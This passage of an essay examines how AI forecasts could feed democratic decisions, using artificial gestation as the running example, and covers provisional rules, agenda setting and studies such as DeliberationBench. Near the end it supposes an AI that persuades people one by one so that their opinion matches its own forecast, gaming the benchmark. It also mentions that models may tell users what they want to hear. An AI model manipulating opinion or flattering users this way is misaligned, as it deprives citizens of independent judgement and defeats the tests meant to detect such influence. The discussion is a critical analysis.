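A provisional rule puts the predicted verdict into effect for a fixed time. Suppose such a rule lets four clinics each gestate 50 babies a year for three years and bars employers from paying for the treatment. The rule lapses after three years unless Parliament confirms it, and a group of MPs can challenge it sooner.

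The number of MPs needed for a challenge matters a great deal. In 2015, 128 MPs voted against mitochondrial donation. If 100 objectors had been enough to cancel a rule, they could have blocked a measure that passed by three to one, but they could not have challenged it at all if the threshold had been 150. It would be safer for an objection to force an early debate and vote than to cancel the rule, because a fairly low threshold would then protect the minority without giving it a veto.

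The expiry date also has to allow for gestations already under way. Clinics would have to stop starting new ones about nine months before it, or the law would have to let them finish any in progress. Otherwise, letting the law expire would mean switching off machines with fetuses inside, and few MPs would vote for that, whatever they thought of the policy.

#### Whether the default tilts the vote

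Even with a well-chosen date, three years of operating clinics could change the result of the vote. Revel and Pénigaud note that the preferences people express depend partly on which alternatives they think are open to them. A vote against licensing before any clinic exists leaves things as they are, but three years later it would close four clinics, put their staff out of work and disappoint women on a waiting list. There could also be up to 600 children by then, whose parents would be effective campaigners for licensing.

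Suppose 48% of MPs would have voted for licences at the start and 51% do so at the end. Parliament confirms the rules and the forecast looks correct, even though MPs would have rejected them without the provisional period. A long list of confirmed rules would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

Some of that three-point shift might be reasonable. An MP who opposed the machines on safety grounds should reconsider if the babies are healthy. The government could choose the clinics' regions by lot to separate the effect of learning from that of familiarity. Everyone could read the same safety results, so a larger change of opinion near the clinics would suggest that jobs, neighbours and habit had also influenced people.

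The expiry date has the opposite effect, because supporters of the rules have to find time for a vote to renew them, much as a Canadian legislature has to renew its use of the notwithstanding clause. The two effects may not cancel out. But an existing ban would also shape opinion, because under a ban nobody meets a child from an artificial womb. The bias is therefore a reason to choose the default carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping whatever law is already in force.

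A sensible test is how easily the country could undo each part. If Parliament rejected the ban on employer payments, employers could start paying the next day, and the ban would probably have done little harm in the meantime. But Parliament could not undo births that resulted from licensing clinics. So ministers might adopt the predicted rule on employers provisionally but wait for a real vote before licensing clinics, unless the lives at stake justified the risk.

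The forecast could most easily replace Parliament's decision when the provisional rules come up for renewal. If Parliament could extend them every three years without a debate, rules based on a forecast might govern artificial wombs for decades, much as some cancer drugs have stayed on sale after their makers missed deadlines to confirm their benefit. A law could permit only one extension and require public hearings while the clinics were operating, so that people used the provisional period to deliberate.

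### Choosing what to debate

A country with 40 new options to consider could not spend a dozen years arguing about each. An AI's forecasts could help it decide which ones need a long debate. If the AI predicted that 90% of people would end up on the same side of a question, a committee and a short debate might be enough. The country could then keep assemblies and long inquiries for questions on which the AI predicted a close result, such as artificial gestation.

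AI has already helped to set the agenda for a public deliberation, though by summarising opinions instead of predicting verdicts. Lazar and Manuali describe Recursive Public, a 2023 project on AI policy. Participants posted short statements on Polis, an online platform, and voted on one another's. A language model grouped the arguments and another tool mapped them, producing a list of priorities. The participants then discussed one of these in depth. Revel and Pénigaud see particular promise in such open-ended input because the officials who set up citizens' assemblies usually choose the questions.

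Software that sorts ideas can also keep people from seeing some of them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) explains that a platform with thousands of proposals cannot ask everyone about all of them, so an algorithm selects which ones each participant sees and rates next. Grossi compares these algorithms to a parliament's rules of order. A designer might want to give more prominence to ideas that few people have seen, but researchers have not yet settled even how to define that aim precisely. Forecasts of public concern have a similar weakness, because there is little evidence of how much people would care about an option that nobody has discussed.

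Suppose the AI marks 36 of the 40 options as easy and is right about 95% of them. Roughly two will get the wrong rule, and with so little debate, perhaps nobody will notice. As an audit, the country could pick three of the 36 by lot for full deliberation. The sample would have only about a one in six chance of including either mistake, but over many years people could learn from the audits how far to trust the sorting.

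Predicted agreement is also a poor guide to which questions are safe to hurry. An AI in the 1930s might have predicted little disagreement over compulsory sterilisation in some places, because few of the people who would suffer from it had any influence. Choosing questions for a short debate therefore requires a second test of how badly a rule could hurt the people on the losing side. Citizens should also be able to force a full debate by petition. A short debate must still end in a real vote, because otherwise using predictions to set the agenda would amount to replacing people's decisions on nine options in ten.

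### When the AI shapes the opinion it reports

All four arrangements rely on people forming views that the AI then reports, predicts or helps to express. If the AI also changes those views, the public may still make the final decision, but much less independently.

AI can take part in a political conversation without changing people's positions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online argument an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither side's policy positions changed. The evidence on the Habermas Machine is less clear. When its statements leaned towards one side, groups did not move significantly further that way, but the estimated effect was in that direction, so a modest influence remains possible.

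Some influence is welcome, since a person who learns a relevant fact from a chatbot may be right to change her mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on which opinions are correct. It compares how people's views change after talking to a model with how views changed in deliberative polls on the same questions. If discussion with fellow citizens and a balanced group of experts is a fair way to change minds, a model that moves people in the same directions is less worrying than one that moves them in other directions.

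Researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Each person talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, while a control group talked about travel.

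About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average, had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, both on the political questions (p = 0.02) and on those about chatbots (p = 0.01). This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

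One result that did not match was the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls but stayed about the same with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. The failure to narrow the gap is a serious shortcoming for a country trying to settle a dispute over artificial wombs, because private conversations with chatbots could inform both sides without bringing them closer.

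The benchmark has other limits, most of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Similar changes of opinion can have different causes. The polls are not a neutral standard, because somebody chose their briefing materials. All the data are American, and results go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A model might also produce different results from a poll because it gave people better information. For such reasons, they advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

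A test of this kind can also fail when a government already has a forecast. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that deliberation would raise support for artificial wombs, then persuades people one by one until support has risen by that amount. The AI would do very well on the test, even though it had steered the public to a conclusion chosen in advance. Comparing public opinion with the forecast can reveal influence in an unexpected direction, but it cannot show that people reached the expected opinion for themselves.

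A chatbot's influence is hardest to check for new options, because no deliberative poll on them has taken place to compare it with. A government could create a comparison by having 600 residents deliberate about artificial wombs, half with an AI's help and half without. If support ended at 60% in the first group and 50% in the second, the AI would probably have made a difference, but the figures would not show which group had reasoned better. The organisers would also have to persuade the second group not to consult a chatbot at home.
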